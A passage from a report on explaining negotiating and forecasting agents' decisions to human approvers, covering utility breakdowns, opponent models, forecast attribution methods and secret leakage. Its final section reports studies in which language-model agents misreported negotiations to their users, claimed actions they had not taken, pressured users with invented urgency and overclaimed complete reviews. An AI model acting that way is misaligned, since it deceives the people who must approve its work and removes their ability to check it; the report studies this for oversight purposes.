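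4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone accepts.
5. Compare the objector's cost in the final division with the cost in AITA's original proposal, and display the path that led there.

In the paper's example, two people share five tasks. AITA gives tasks 2 and 5 to one of them, who objects that task 5 alone is enough work. According to the explanation, a proposal that the objector do only task 5 would fail, and so would AITA's next proposal, which gives the objector tasks 4 and 5. The other person would then propose that the objector do tasks 2, 4 and 5, and the objector would have to accept, ending up with one more task than in AITA's original offer.

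Zahedi and colleagues argue that AITA can always produce such an explanation, because if the objection led to a division that everyone accepted and that burdened the objector less, AITA would already have proposed it. The explanations were also fairly short in simulations with two people and five projects. The longest had eight steps, out of a possible 31. People needed longer explanations when they underestimated how burdensome the work was for their colleagues.

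Zahedi and colleagues also tested the explanations on students, 38 in one study and 40 in another. Most thought AITA's proposals were fair, and the rest rated the explanations. In the study that compared three types of explanation, raters found the simulated negotiation more convincing than a bare assertion that others would object or a full list of everyone's costs, but not significantly easier to understand. The published statistics imply only nine ratings of each type.

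This approach could be adapted for the buyer, who might ask why the agent doesn't propose $10.50 with the other terms unchanged. The agent's model of the supplier predicts a refusal. If the refusal and the next exchange used another 8% of the time, the agent's target would fall to 0.52 and it would propose $10.93, which the model predicts the supplier would accept. The buyer would read, "Asking for $10.50 now would probably lead to a deal at $10.93."

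This explanation is much less reliable than AITA's. AITA knows everyone's true costs, and Zahedi and colleagues don't account for deception. The buyer's agent has only an estimate of what the supplier wants, so it can't offer the same guarantee. The extra 13 cents also come from the agent's own concession rule. If the supplier refuses $10.50, the buyer could still propose $10.80 next. The explanation accurately describes what the agent would do, but the buyer could reasonably do something else.

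### Describing both sides' strategies

A description of the agent's own strategy can be very short: "The agent lowers its demands evenly as time passes, whatever the supplier does. On the current terms, it will go up to $11.00 by the deadline." A conventional agent can generate this description directly from its settings. The description covers every remaining offer, so an approver who reviews each one can see where the negotiation is heading.

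The supplier's strategy is harder to describe, because the agent sees only offers. Koeman, Hindriks and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Recognising and Explaining Bidding Strategies in Negotiation Support Systems*, using the Pocket Negotiator, a program that advises people while they negotiate. They covered four typical strategies: a hardheaded opponent barely moves, a conceder keeps giving way, a tit-for-tat player roughly mirrors the other side's moves, and a random player fits none of these patterns.

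The program compares the opponent's last two offers using the user's own utility function. It counts the move as a concession if the second offer scores noticeably higher, as selfish if it scores noticeably lower, and as silent if the score has hardly changed. It then checks whether the move fits the strategy that the user believes the opponent is following. When the move did not fit, the program at first explained only that a player with this strategy would not typically respond that way. After two pilot studies, Koeman and colleagues had it name the strategies that fit the move better instead. Among the 84 people who completed the experiment, those who received explanations correctly identified the strategies of 15.3% more opponents, though their task was to name the strategy and not to get a good deal.

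The program measures moves on the buyer's scale, so it counts a move as a concession even if the supplier gives up nothing. Suppose the supplier's previous offer of $11.00, payment in 30 days and 1,200 units scores 0.30, and its latest offer scores 0.44. If the agent's own last concession was worth only 0.04, the buyer might read, "The supplier gave more than it received, which fits a conceder better than tit-for-tat." But the supplier may have plenty of cash and not mind waiting for payment.

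A few offers also provide little evidence of an opponent's strategy. Koeman, Hindriks and colleagues (2021), in *How to Recognize and Explain Bidding Strategies in Negotiation Support Systems*, say that negotiations in the United States typically have no more than three bidding rounds. They describe a sequence of moves that identifies the opponent's strategy in three or four rounds, unless the opponent is playing randomly. To distinguish a conceder from a tit-for-tat player, the user first concedes and then takes something back. This test could damage the relationship with a real supplier, so the explanation should usually name all the strategies that still fit the offers.

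### When the utility function is wrong

All these explanations take the agent's utility function as given. If that function doesn't match what the firm wants, a faithful explanation will make a bad offer look justified.

An agent can easily get its user's preferences wrong. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* lists the difficulty of eliciting preferences among the main obstacles to wider use of negotiating agents. *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* describes how the program converts the preferences users express in qualitative terms into weighted sums. People don't necessarily value things that way, and their preferences can change during a negotiation.

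The buyer's commitment score, for example, has even steps from 800 to 1,000 to 1,200 units. If the demand forecast of 1,100 units is sound and its errors are normally distributed, the average number of unsold units would be about 5 at a commitment of 800, 38 at 1,000 and 138 at 1,200, so the second step would add three times as much surplus as the first.

The score becomes more misleading after a customer for 150 units cancels and the forecast drops to 950. The average surplus is then about 25 units with a commitment of 800 and 105 with 1,000. The agent gives the same score to its own offer and to a deal for 800 units at $11.13. The second deal's higher price would add roughly $300, but the deal would avoid about 80 unsold units that would have cost the firm about $870. The second deal is better unless the firm could recover around two thirds of that $870. The breakdown by issue would still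 credit the agent's offer with +0.10 for its commitment, which would accurately reflect the agent's calculation.

The approver therefore needs to see what each term means outside the utility function, such as the expected number of unsold units. Showing how far a weight could be off before the comparison changed also helps. The supplier's offer would score as well as the agent's only if the weight on payment rose from 0.20 to about 0.37, with the increase taken from the weight on price. A buyer who suspects that the payment weight is slightly too low doesn't need to settle that before deciding on the offer.

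### When the reason is a guess about the supplier

Suppose a supplier's first three offers all specify 30 days' credit and its latest offers 90, but the buyer's agent asks for only 60. An agent that estimates preferences from how often each value appears in the offers will infer that early payment matters to the supplier, and will offer to pay sooner to seek a lower price. "The supplier values early payment" is then faithful to the agent's reasoning, but the latest offer suggests that the agent's estimate may be out of date.

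In its last move, the supplier offered 60 more days of credit and raised the price by 20 cents, or 10 cents for each 30 days. If that is what credit costs the supplier, it should be as happy with $10.90 and 90 days as with $10.80 and 60 days, and the switch would raise the buyer's score from 0.56 to 0.63. Credit may cost the supplier more than that, since part of the move may have been a concession, but the buyer could find out by asking.

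Koeman and colleagues acknowledge that the Pocket Negotiator has the same weakness. Its picture of the possible deals and its advice on what to bid both depend on an estimate of the opponent's preferences, so an error in the estimate makes both wrong. They also consider how to interpret an offer that could have been better for both sides. The opponent may not have noticed, may have different preferences from those the program estimated, or may be trying to seem unpredictable, and each possibility calls for a different response.

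An approver can do more with the evidence behind an agent's estimate than with the estimate alone. The software could show a buyer that the supplier asked for 30 days in three offers and 90 days in the latest one, and let the buyer correct the agent's estimate of the supplier's preferences. A buyer who knows that the supplier has just received a large bank loan can interpret those offers better than the agent can. The software could also repeat the agent's choice using several different estimates that fit the supplier's offers. If the agent would ask for 60 days under nearly all of them, the choice of estimate hardly affects the offer. If it would ask for 90 days under half of them, the buyer should know that before approving.

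### Keeping the explanation from the supplier

*The current state of automated negotiation theory* describes a conflict between making an agent predictable and making it perform well. The agent's user must be able to predict its actions, but a counterparty who can also predict them will exploit the agent. The agent should therefore be predictable only to its user.

Several of the explanations above would be valuable to the supplier. The description of the agent's strategy reveals that the agent will pay $11.00 if the supplier waits. Counterfactuals are almost as revealing. A supplier who learns from them that the buyer's limit is $11.00 with 60 days' credit and $10.67 with 30 days also learns what a month of credit is worth to the buyer. In Liu's experiments, a counterparty that learned the reservation value could take the whole gain.

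An approver might forward such an explanation by accident. The risk is greater with a language model, because the same program may write both the explanation for the buyer and the messages to the supplier. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that such an agent may use everything the principal has told it but must not disclose anything that would give the other side an advantage. To measure leaks, they had a second model, which didn't know the principal's secrets, try to reconstruct them from each reply. GPT-5.5 leaked 19% of what it should have protected and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11%, with each secret weighted by how harmful its disclosure would be. Newer models have since replaced both.

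Instructions to be loyal lowered the figure for GPT-5.5 to 16% but raised it for Claude Opus 4.8 to 12%. Training small models to protect secrets worked better, and one model's figure fell from 37% to 6%. After training, leaks typically occurred when the agent supported a legitimate request with a fact nobody had asked for. Giving reasons involves adding such facts, so an agent that gets into the habit of explaining itself to its principal may well do the same with the supplier.

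The approver needs to see the buyer's limit to check the offer properly, although hiding it would prevent some leaks. It is better for one component to write the full explanation for the approver and for another, with no access to the limit or that explanation, to write to the supplier. The approval screen could also include the test used by Huang and colleagues. Before the buyer approves a message, a second model would read the correspondence as the supplier sees it and estimate the buyer's limit. If the estimate is close to $11.00, the message needs rewriting.

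An explanation can also disclose too much about other people. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) describes a shared taxi that drops Alice off before Bob. Bob may find this fairer if he learns that Alice has to teach at eight, but Alice may not want a stranger to know her timetable. Similarly, an agent that bargains for several firms might justify an offer with something it learned about the supplier while working for another client.

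### Language models without a utility function

Language models usually explain their offers in prose. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes an approval request for a deal in which the user would give up $43 and keep $57. The agent explains that the other side held firm at $43 and that the user had told it to accept in that case. The user can check both statements against the correspondence, but the request includes no score, limit or alternative deal to compare the proposal with.

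A firm can write its own utility function and use it to score a language model's offers. The resulting breakdown helps the firm judge whether an offer is good, but it may not explain why the model made it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models bargain over ten terms of a car sale, with randomly chosen weights on those terms for each side. The final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed, and had little to do with how much weight the buyer or the seller put on price. It would be false to say that such an agent agreed to a price because of its weights, even though its instructions were based on them.

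The agents' reasoning about the counterparty had a similar problem. In some negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The sellers often described those priorities correctly in their reasoning, but then made concessions on them without getting enough in return. On a scale where 0 is the seller's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal, the sellers' average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while buyers did better. An approver who read the reasoning would have been impressed by the agent's understanding of the buyer, even though the deals were worse for the seller on average.

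Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. This made individual offers easier to follow but didn't lead to more efficient deals. Informed agents failed to reach a deal in 20% of negotiations with this requirement and 13% without it. The main experiments used one model, Qwen3-235B, though a second model gave similar results. Stronger models may make better use of the information they have, so a firm should test the model it uses.

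Counterfactuals also work fairly well for language models, because a firm can rerun a negotiation with one thing changed. If the agent's offer rises by 15 cents whenever the supplier opens 40 cents higher, the opening price is influencing the offer, whatever reason the agent gives. The same model can respond differently to identical messages, so a reliable comparison takes many runs.

Simulated negotiations can also help explain an offer. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model queries a simulator about, for instance, what would have happened if one car had turned or had not been there. After several rounds, the model writes an explanation from the results. AXIS must be able to run the agent, but it doesn't need access to the agent's reasoning.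 In ten driving scenarios, simulation made the explanations seem more correct, although the judge was another language model. A version for negotiation would need a simulated supplier, and its explanations would be only as reliable as the guess about how the real supplier behaves.

An agent's strategy can also be described from its behaviour alone. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the offers that four small OpenAI models made when bargaining over a house. The curves show where an agent's offers centre, how far they move, how fast, and when. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini usually sold at $225,000 and, as the seller, often revealed its limit early. An approver should know that about an agent, even without knowing the cause. The pattern may not hold for a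 different model or product.

Conventional software can choose the offer instead. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) mentions ASTRA, a system in which a language model uses tools to optimise its offers. If such a tool chooses the offer using the firm's own utility function, and the model only puts that offer into words, the score breakdown and the counterfactuals describe how the offer was actually chosen.

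## How can a forecast be explained?

The buyer's offer commits the firm to 1,000 units, and whether that is wise depends on the forecast of 1,100. Suppose all customer orders still stand, and the forecast assumes a sales promotion that the marketing department cancelled this morning. The buyer knows about the cancellation, but the forecasting agent has no record of it. A good explanation would let the buyer notice the conflict before signing.

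### Splitting the forecast into parts

Some models build a forecast from parts that a planner can read directly. Prophet, a forecasting program from Meta, uses the formula

y = g + s + h + error

where g is the underlying level and its trend, s is the seasonal pattern, and h is the effect of holidays and other known events. The error is whatever the other parts leave unexplained, and the forecast treats it as zero. For the buyer, the sum is

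1,000 (level) − 120 (season) + 220 (promotion) = 1,100

The promotion has its own entry, so the buyer can see the problem and remove the 220 units. That leaves a forecast of 880.

The cancellation makes the commitment much riskier. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the interval from 850 to 1,350 implies a standard deviation of about 195 units. The commitment of 1,000 is now 120 units above the forecast, so the chance that demand will fall short of it rises from 30% to about 73%. The average number of unsold units rises from 38 to about 152, which would have cost the firm more than $1,600. These figures assume that the cancellation doesn't change the standard deviation.

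The split is less clear when effects multiply, because it depends on which effect is counted first. Suppose the season lowers demand by 12% and the promotion raises it by 25%, so a baseline of 1,000 becomes 1,000 × 0.88 × 1.25 = 1,100. Counting the season first gives −120 for the season and +220 for the promotion, but counting the promotion first gives −150 for the season and +250 for the promotion. A buyer who saw the second version and subtracted 250 to remove the promotion would get 850, although the model's forecast without the promotion is 880.

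Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, deal with this by having the user fix the order of the effects. In their tests the order was weekday, price, promotion, holiday, and each effect could depend only on those before it. A promotion can therefore add more on a Saturday than on a Tuesday, but the weekday effect is the same with or without a promotion. Feddersen and Cleophas intend planners to change one effect at a time instead of the total. Such a change is exact only if no later effect depends on the one the planner changes.

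The readable format lost little accuracy when Feddersen and Cleophas tested it on data from three retailers. The model's average percentage error was clearly lower than Prophet's on all three, and close to that of a much less transparent neural network. But they selected products with high and steady sales, and did not try the model with planners. Neural networks still calculate each effect, so a buyer could see that the promotion adds 220 units without learning why it doesn't add 150.

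### Dividing the forecast among its inputs

Many forecasting models have no such parts. Feature attribution divides their output among the inputs afterwards, and the two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, applied both to a company's sales forecasts. LIME works as follows:

1. Create many variations of the inputs behind the forecast.
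2. Run the model on each variation.
3. Give more weight to the variations closest to the real case.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the results.
5. Read each input's contribution from the simple model.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, the same rule that can share a deal's score among its terms. For each input j, it averages the difference

forecast with input j − forecast without input j

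over different combinations of the other inputs. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a set of reference data. The contributions then add up to the difference between this forecast and the average forecast for the reference data, which serves as the baseline.

The baseline affects how much credit the promotion gets. Suppose the model adds 220 units in any month with a promotion, and a quarter of the months in the reference data had one. The average forecast is then 1,055, and SHAP explains the buyer's forecast as 1,055 − 120 (season) + 165 (promotion). The promotion gets 165 rather than 220 because the baseline already includes a quarter of its effect. A buyer who subtracts 165 to remove the promotion's effect gets 935 units and a 63% chance of a shortfall, instead of 880 and 73%. If the reference data covered only months with promotions,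 the promotion's contribution would be zero, and the buyer would have no reason to consider it.

Correlated inputs make SHAP values harder to interpret. Suppose the firm always advertises when it runs a promotion, and the inputs include advertising spending, although the model ignores it. One version of SHAP fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, so it considers promotions without advertising, which never happened, and credits the promotion with all 165 units. Another version fills in values that fit the known inputs. Because advertising spending reveals whether there is a promotion, this version credits each of the two inputs with about 83 units. A buyer who subtracts 83 units for the promotion gets 1,017 and may conclude that the commitment is still below expected demand. Both versions are mathematically sound, but the second gives credit to inputs that the model ignores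 if they help predict the ones it uses.

Grouping related inputs helps here, because a single entry for promotion and advertising would show the full 165. *Semantic XAI for contextualized demand forecasting explanations* (Rožanec and Mladenić, 2021) describes a system that shows planners broad concepts instead of individual inputs, such as "economic context" for economic output, unemployment and an index of purchasing managers' views. The system also adds news stories that match an input's keywords and dates. These stories may help a planner judge the forecast, but a match doesn't mean that the reported event influenced it.

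Lay readers like feature attribution, but they often infer more from it than it shows. All participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, understood it intuitively. But some assumed that the contributions were causal or that the inputs were independent, and one planned to target the biggest factors to improve the outcome. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants saw how much a model relied on each input and wrongly inferred from this whether the input had raised or lowered a particular prediction.

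Experts make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) criticises published papers for claiming that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its contribution. No standard method supports this without strong extra assumptions. The confusion arises easily. In the work by Saluja and colleagues, the consultancy Futurice wanted to know how its sales activities affected the number of deals it closed. LIME and SHAP can show how a model uses the records of those activities, but they can't show that doing more of an activity would bring in more deals. Staff may be most active when customers are already interested.

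For the cancelled promotion, it is better to rerun the model with the promotion and any separately counted advertising switched off. This gives 880 whatever the baseline, but it is still only the model's answer. If past promotions always ran just before a public holiday, part of the 220 units may be holiday demand that will arrive anyway. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) raises the concern that such what-if results may lead lay people to mistake a model's patterns for real causes.

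### Explaining a forecast that went badly wrong

Analysts at the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize were interested in more complex sales models but found it hard to accept large errors they couldn't explain. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) presents a method developed for them, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP). It gives a contrastive explanation of why a forecast had a large error instead of a reasonable one.

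Lucic and colleagues first tried LIME, which was little help because it picked out much the same inputs for good and bad forecasts. Advertising costs, for instance, made up 18.8% of the top-five inputs for forecasts with large errors and 18.7% for the rest. MC-BRP uses LIME only as a first step. It counts an error as large if it exceeds the upper quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles, and then proceeds as follows:

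1. Find the five inputs that LIME rates as most important to the forecast.
2. For each one, draw 10,000 random values from the range that is normal among reasonable forecasts.
3. Replace the original value with each of these in turn and rerun the model.
4. Keep the altered cases in which the new forecast is close enough to actual sales.
5. For each input, report the average across those cases, plus or minus one standard deviation, as its reasonable range. Also report whether forecast sales rise or fall as the input increases.

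In the published example, a store had advertising costs of 18,161, above the reasonable range of 8,290 to 15,322, and a floor area of 2,014, above the range of 972 to 1,725. All five inputs were outside their ranges. The explanation shows that the store was unlike those the model handles well. It isn't advice, because making sales easier to predict is not a good reason to shrink a store.

Seventy-five people from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam took part in the user study. The 44 who saw MC-BRP explanations used them to judge whether a forecast would have a large error, and 84.1% answered correctly on each of two questions. 75.0% succeeded in changing the inputs so that the error would be reasonable. The other 31 participants saw no explanations and couldn't attempt these tasks, so the study didn't measure how much the explanations helped.

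When both groups rated their attitudes to the model, people who had seen explanations agreed significantly more that they understood why it made large errors. They were no more likely to trust it, support its use, or consider its output mostly reasonable. That is a sensible reaction to learning why a model fails. However, Lucic and colleagues recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random.

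The method can't help the buyer before signing, because step 4 requires the actual sales figure. A warning about unusual inputs would be a weak substitute. All five inputs were outside their ranges in 48% of the forecasts with large errors and in 24% of the others. Only 4% of forecasts had large errors, so a warning with those rates would be correct about 8% of the time. It would also miss the cancelled promotion, because a month with a promotion isn't unusual.

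### Ranges, scenarios and past accuracy

An interval from 850 to 1,350 shows that the forecast is uncertain, but not what it assumes. Rožanec and Mladenić argue that planners need reasons and context in addition to the forecast and its uncertainty. Converting the interval into a 30% chance of a shortfall makes it far more useful for judging the commitment, but the buyer still can't tell from it that the promotion matters.

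Scenarios reveal an assumption by changing it. This table uses the same normal distribution as before to show the chance that demand will fall short of each possible commitment.

| Commitment | Promotion goes ahead (forecast 1,100) | Promotion cancelled (forecast 880) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 units | 6% | 34% |
| 1,000 units | 30% | 73% |
| 1,200 units | 70% | 95% |

A buyer who sees the second column will remember this morning's news and see that a commitment of 800 units now carries roughly the risk that 1,000 did before. The table is useful even if the news is only a rumour. If the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance of cancellation, the chance of a shortfall at 1,000 units is about 52%. But somebody has to choose which assumptions to vary, and scenarios for the price of oil would not have helped. It is best to vary assumptions that the approver may know something about and that would change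 the decision if they were wrong.

Past accuracy is easy to display. Lucic and colleagues gave all their participants a scatter plot of predicted against actual sales, with a pie chart showing the 4% of forecasts that had large errors. The buyer could also check how often the forecast intervals contained actual demand. Over 24 months, an 80% interval should contain it about 19 times, and if it did so only 12 times, the 30% is probably wrong too. But a good record can be falsely reassuring, because it comes mostly from months when planned promotions took place.

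The choice of accuracy measure can also change which forecaster looks more accurate. Liao and colleagues, who built the forecast-revising agent at Trip.com, tested it over 126 days. The agent's average error was 18.9% of actual sales, compared with 27.3% for Prophet, but its average error in units was slightly larger than Prophet's. The error in units is more relevant to a buyer who pays for every unsold unit.

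Recent errors may be worth showing separately. Liao and colleagues stored the ratio of actual to predicted sales after each week. Sales were 2.5% above the baseline forecast in the first week and 18.1% above in the second. The records made the agent slightly less accurate in the second week, when they covered only one earlier week, but in the third week its error was 5.2% with them and 8.0% without. Three weeks are too few to show that the method works, but a planner could use the same ratios to spot a forecast that is falling further below actual sales.

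### Reasons in writing

A language model can turn any of this into prose. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt, 2026) presents a system that explains forecasts made by a separate model. It extracts the kinds of reasons analysts gave in past reports, looks up current data and news for each, and has a language model write the explanation. Requiring evidence reduces how much the language model invents. But the system never examines the forecasting model, so the explanation is an argument for the forecast and may leave out what produced it.

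Mundhra and colleagues judged the explanations on readability, consistency and persuasiveness. OpenAI's o3 wrote only five of them, which another language model rated as more persuasive than analysts' reports in half of the comparisons and equally persuasive in the rest. An explanation could do well on all three measures and still justify the 1,100 units by citing consumer confidence, without mentioning the promotion.

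Another way to test an explanation is to see whether a reader can reconstruct the forecast from it. In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in place of a human reader, giving it the past data and the explanation and asking it to predict the model's forecast. Explanations generally helped, but explanations of a random forecast sometimes helped almost as much. For one model's tourism forecasts, GPT-4's error score was 0.67 with no explanation, 0.54 with an explanation of a random forecast, and 0.52 with the right one. Much of the benefit in that case apparently came from the general description of the data. The right explanation had a larger advantage over the random one for some other models.

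Systems that revise a baseline forecast in recorded steps give the approver more concrete evidence to check. Each revision by the Trip.com agent must include a reason, evidence and a confidence level. For New Year 2026, the agent multiplied the baseline by 0.60, citing sales of 808 on 1 January 2025, compared with 1,337 on the next day, a normal workday. A planner can check that 808 divided by 1,337 is about 0.60, and may object that the revision relies on a single holiday.

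For the buyer, a record in this style might look as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Spring promotion |
| Change | Add 220 units to the baseline of 880 |
| Reason | Past spring promotions raised monthly sales by 190 to 250 units |
| Evidence | Sales records for three years; marketing calendar dated 3 March |
| Confidence | 0.7 |

The buyer can see that the marketing calendar is out of date and reverse this one change. The confidence level is easier to misunderstand. In the instructions that Liao and colleagues gave the agent, 0.7 means one strong piece of evidence, not a 70% chance that the change is right, and 0.9 means two pieces of evidence that agree. A revision based only on a user's instruction gets 0.3, the lowest level, and the agent also ranks such instructions below historical data. A buyer who reports the cancellation may therefore have to make sure that the agent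 acts on it.

Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting*, trained a language model, CastReasoner, to decide whether to retain a baseline forecast, revise part of it, or reconstruct it entirely. The model first looks for relevant evidence and works out when and how strongly each piece should affect the forecast, then compares this with the baseline. The decision alone would be useful to an approver, who could spend less time on retained forecasts. In test cases where other language models found no relevant evidence, CastReasoner retained the baseline 78.8% of the time, so it changed about one in five of these forecasts without an apparent reason.

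Gao and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning affects the forecast. They kept the inputs the same and removed, shuffled or corrupted the reasoning before the model produced its forecast. Across data on electricity demand, wind power and air quality, removing the reasoning increased the average error by 3% to 10%, and corrupting it increased the error by 8% to 26%. The reasoning therefore affects the forecasts, but these averages don't establish that a particular stated reason led to a particular change.

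A second model can check whether the forecast fits the known facts. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) includes a checker that reads a description of events and scores a forecast from 0 to 9, based on whether each event's effect appears with the right direction, size and timing. A checker like this should give the forecast of 1,100 a low score, but only if the buyer or someone else has told it that the promotion was off.

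### Forecasts of one-off events

Some forecasts have no series of past values to split into level and season. For example, the buyer might want to know the chance that a strike will close the supplier's port in April. For such questions, most language model agents collect news, discuss it in prose and then state a probability.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, make the agent show its calculation instead. It starts with a base probability p₀ from a quantitative model, converts this into odds, and multiplies the odds by a number for each further piece of evidence:

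odds = p₀/(1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

probability = odds/(1 + odds)

Each LR, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Suppose strikes have closed the port in one April out of five, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The agent assigns an LR of 2 to the union's vote to strike and 0.8 to the resumption of talks. Multiplying the starting odds by both gives odds of 0.4, or a probability of about 29%.

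This format lets the buyer look for double counting. If the agent also listed a newspaper report about the same vote as another factor of 2, the probability would rise to 44% without any new information. Cao and colleagues have the agent check that no factor is already counted in the base probability or overlaps with another factor. Dropping either check made forecasts less accurate, although that test covered only 37 events.

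The structured method also beat prose in a larger test on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The test used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the structured method lowered the score from 0.134 to 0.123. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the base probability. On questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the added factors improved this only to 0.094. For share prices, the agent usually calculated the base probability from a probability distribution and a threshold, as with the buyer's 30%. An approver with little time should therefore check the base probability first.

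Cao and colleagues then used another language model to compare the factors in share price forecasts with what later happened. The direction was right for 73% of factors and the size for 66%, and the agent exaggerated effects much more often than it understated them. The agent also missed about a quarter of the relevant factors that it could have found at the time. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad rise in share prices in April 2026, but only about half of the forecasts for 22 April listed it as a factor, even though it often appeared in the agent's search summaries. An approver who had read the news that week could have noticed the omission far more easily in a short list of factors than in several paragraphs.

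## Can the approver believe the agent's own account?

In the $43 deal described earlier, a language model agent had instructions to offer $42 first and accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent never offered $42, but in the approval request it told its user that it had accepted $43, as instructed, because the other side had held firm. The user couldn't see the messages between the two agents and approved the deal.

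Suppose the buyer's agent now writes, "The supplier turned down $10.67. I'm asking for 60 days to pay because the supplier wants its money early, and I expect it to accept $10.80." The message contains three kinds of statement, and the buyer has to check each in a different way.

| Statement | Kind | How the buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier turned down $10.67 | Report of what happened | Look it up in the correspondence now |
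| The agent chose 60 days because the supplier wants its money early | Reason for the choice | Rerun the agent with different inputs, which gives only indirect evidence |
| The supplier will accept $10.80 | Prediction of what the other side will do | Wait for the answer, and keep a record of many such predictions |

### Reports of what happened

The $43 deal comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PRESENT, a framework for testing how agents behave when the person they act for takes part in the negotiation. Two agents running the same model bargained in seven games. Five were about a price, an hourly rate or a sum of money. In the other two, the agents divided camping supplies or a set of books, hats and balls.

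Pan and colleagues used eight models from four families. In half of the 11,200 runs, neither agent had a user, and each worked from written preferences. In the other half, one agent had a user who briefed it at the start, answered its questions and had to consent before a deal took effect. Two OpenAI language models filled the other roles. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and marked bad behaviour.

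Agents behaved wrongly towards their own user in 14.3% of games. Most of this was misreporting (13.0% of games), where the agent told its user something that contradicted the negotiation or left out an important alternative. In 3.3% of games an agent claimed an action it hadn't taken, and in 2.5% one pressured its user with invented urgency. One agent said it would close the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

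The misreporting rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older, smaller Anthropic model. Without that model, the average would be about 8%. A firm therefore learns little about its own agent from the overall average.

Instructions from the user raised payouts, but misreporting by the agent did not. Compared with having no user, an active user raised payouts by 13.7% on average, and a user who gave only an opening briefing raised them by 7.0%. A passive user, who answered every message with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", made no difference. Agents still behaved wrongly towards passive users in 8.6% of games, so an approver who accepts everything risks false reports without getting a higher payout.

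The gains came mainly from haggling over a single number, with gains of 35.8% when the agents bargained over the price of one good and 25.9% when they split $100. An active user made no significant difference in the two games where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently. The buyer's contract involves both haggling and trading, so the average of 13.7% may not apply to it.

Much of the bad behaviour occurs when the agent asks for consent. In a smaller test with four models, removing the consent step cut the rate of bad behaviour towards users from 13.4% to 4.3%. But removing that step also removes the user's chance to refuse, so the result doesn't justify abolishing approval. Showing the user the whole correspondence barely changed the rate, which was 13.9%, so it didn't make the agents more truthful. It may still help users catch false reports, since the rate includes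 false reports whether or not users catch them.

In one game, a record of the real terms helped a user catch an agent's mistake. The agent had told the user that the other side was offering both hats and the ball, when the offer included only the hats. It repeated the mistake in its request for final consent and blamed the system for the mismatch. But the test software had attached the real terms to the request, and the user refused. The software also attached the real terms to the $43 deal, where they didn't help because the agent had misreported how the negotiation went rather than what the deal contained.

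PRESENT's main weakness is that its users were simulated and had explicit preferences. Real buyers may be vaguer, busier or more suspicious. The choice of model to simulate the user seems to matter less, since the misreporting rate ranged only from 13.5% to 16.2% across three models tested in two of the games. Pan and colleagues also checked the judge against one author's labels for 20 negotiations. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for whole negotiations. The judge belongs to the same GPT-5.6 family as the two models with the lowest misreporting rates, so leniency towards related models could explain part of their advantage.

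Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that false reports aren't limited to these games. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files, such as a billing service's code. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. A buyer should therefore be careful with an agent's claim to have compared every supplier's quote.

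Smyth and colleagues could search an agent's log to find out which files it had opened, so they did not have to guess at its intentions. The same kind of search would show which quotes the buyer's agent had opened.

A report can also mislead by omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, and found that the final report referred to only about one action in eleven. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it did. The $43 request fits this pattern, since it read as if the agent had followed the user's instructions.

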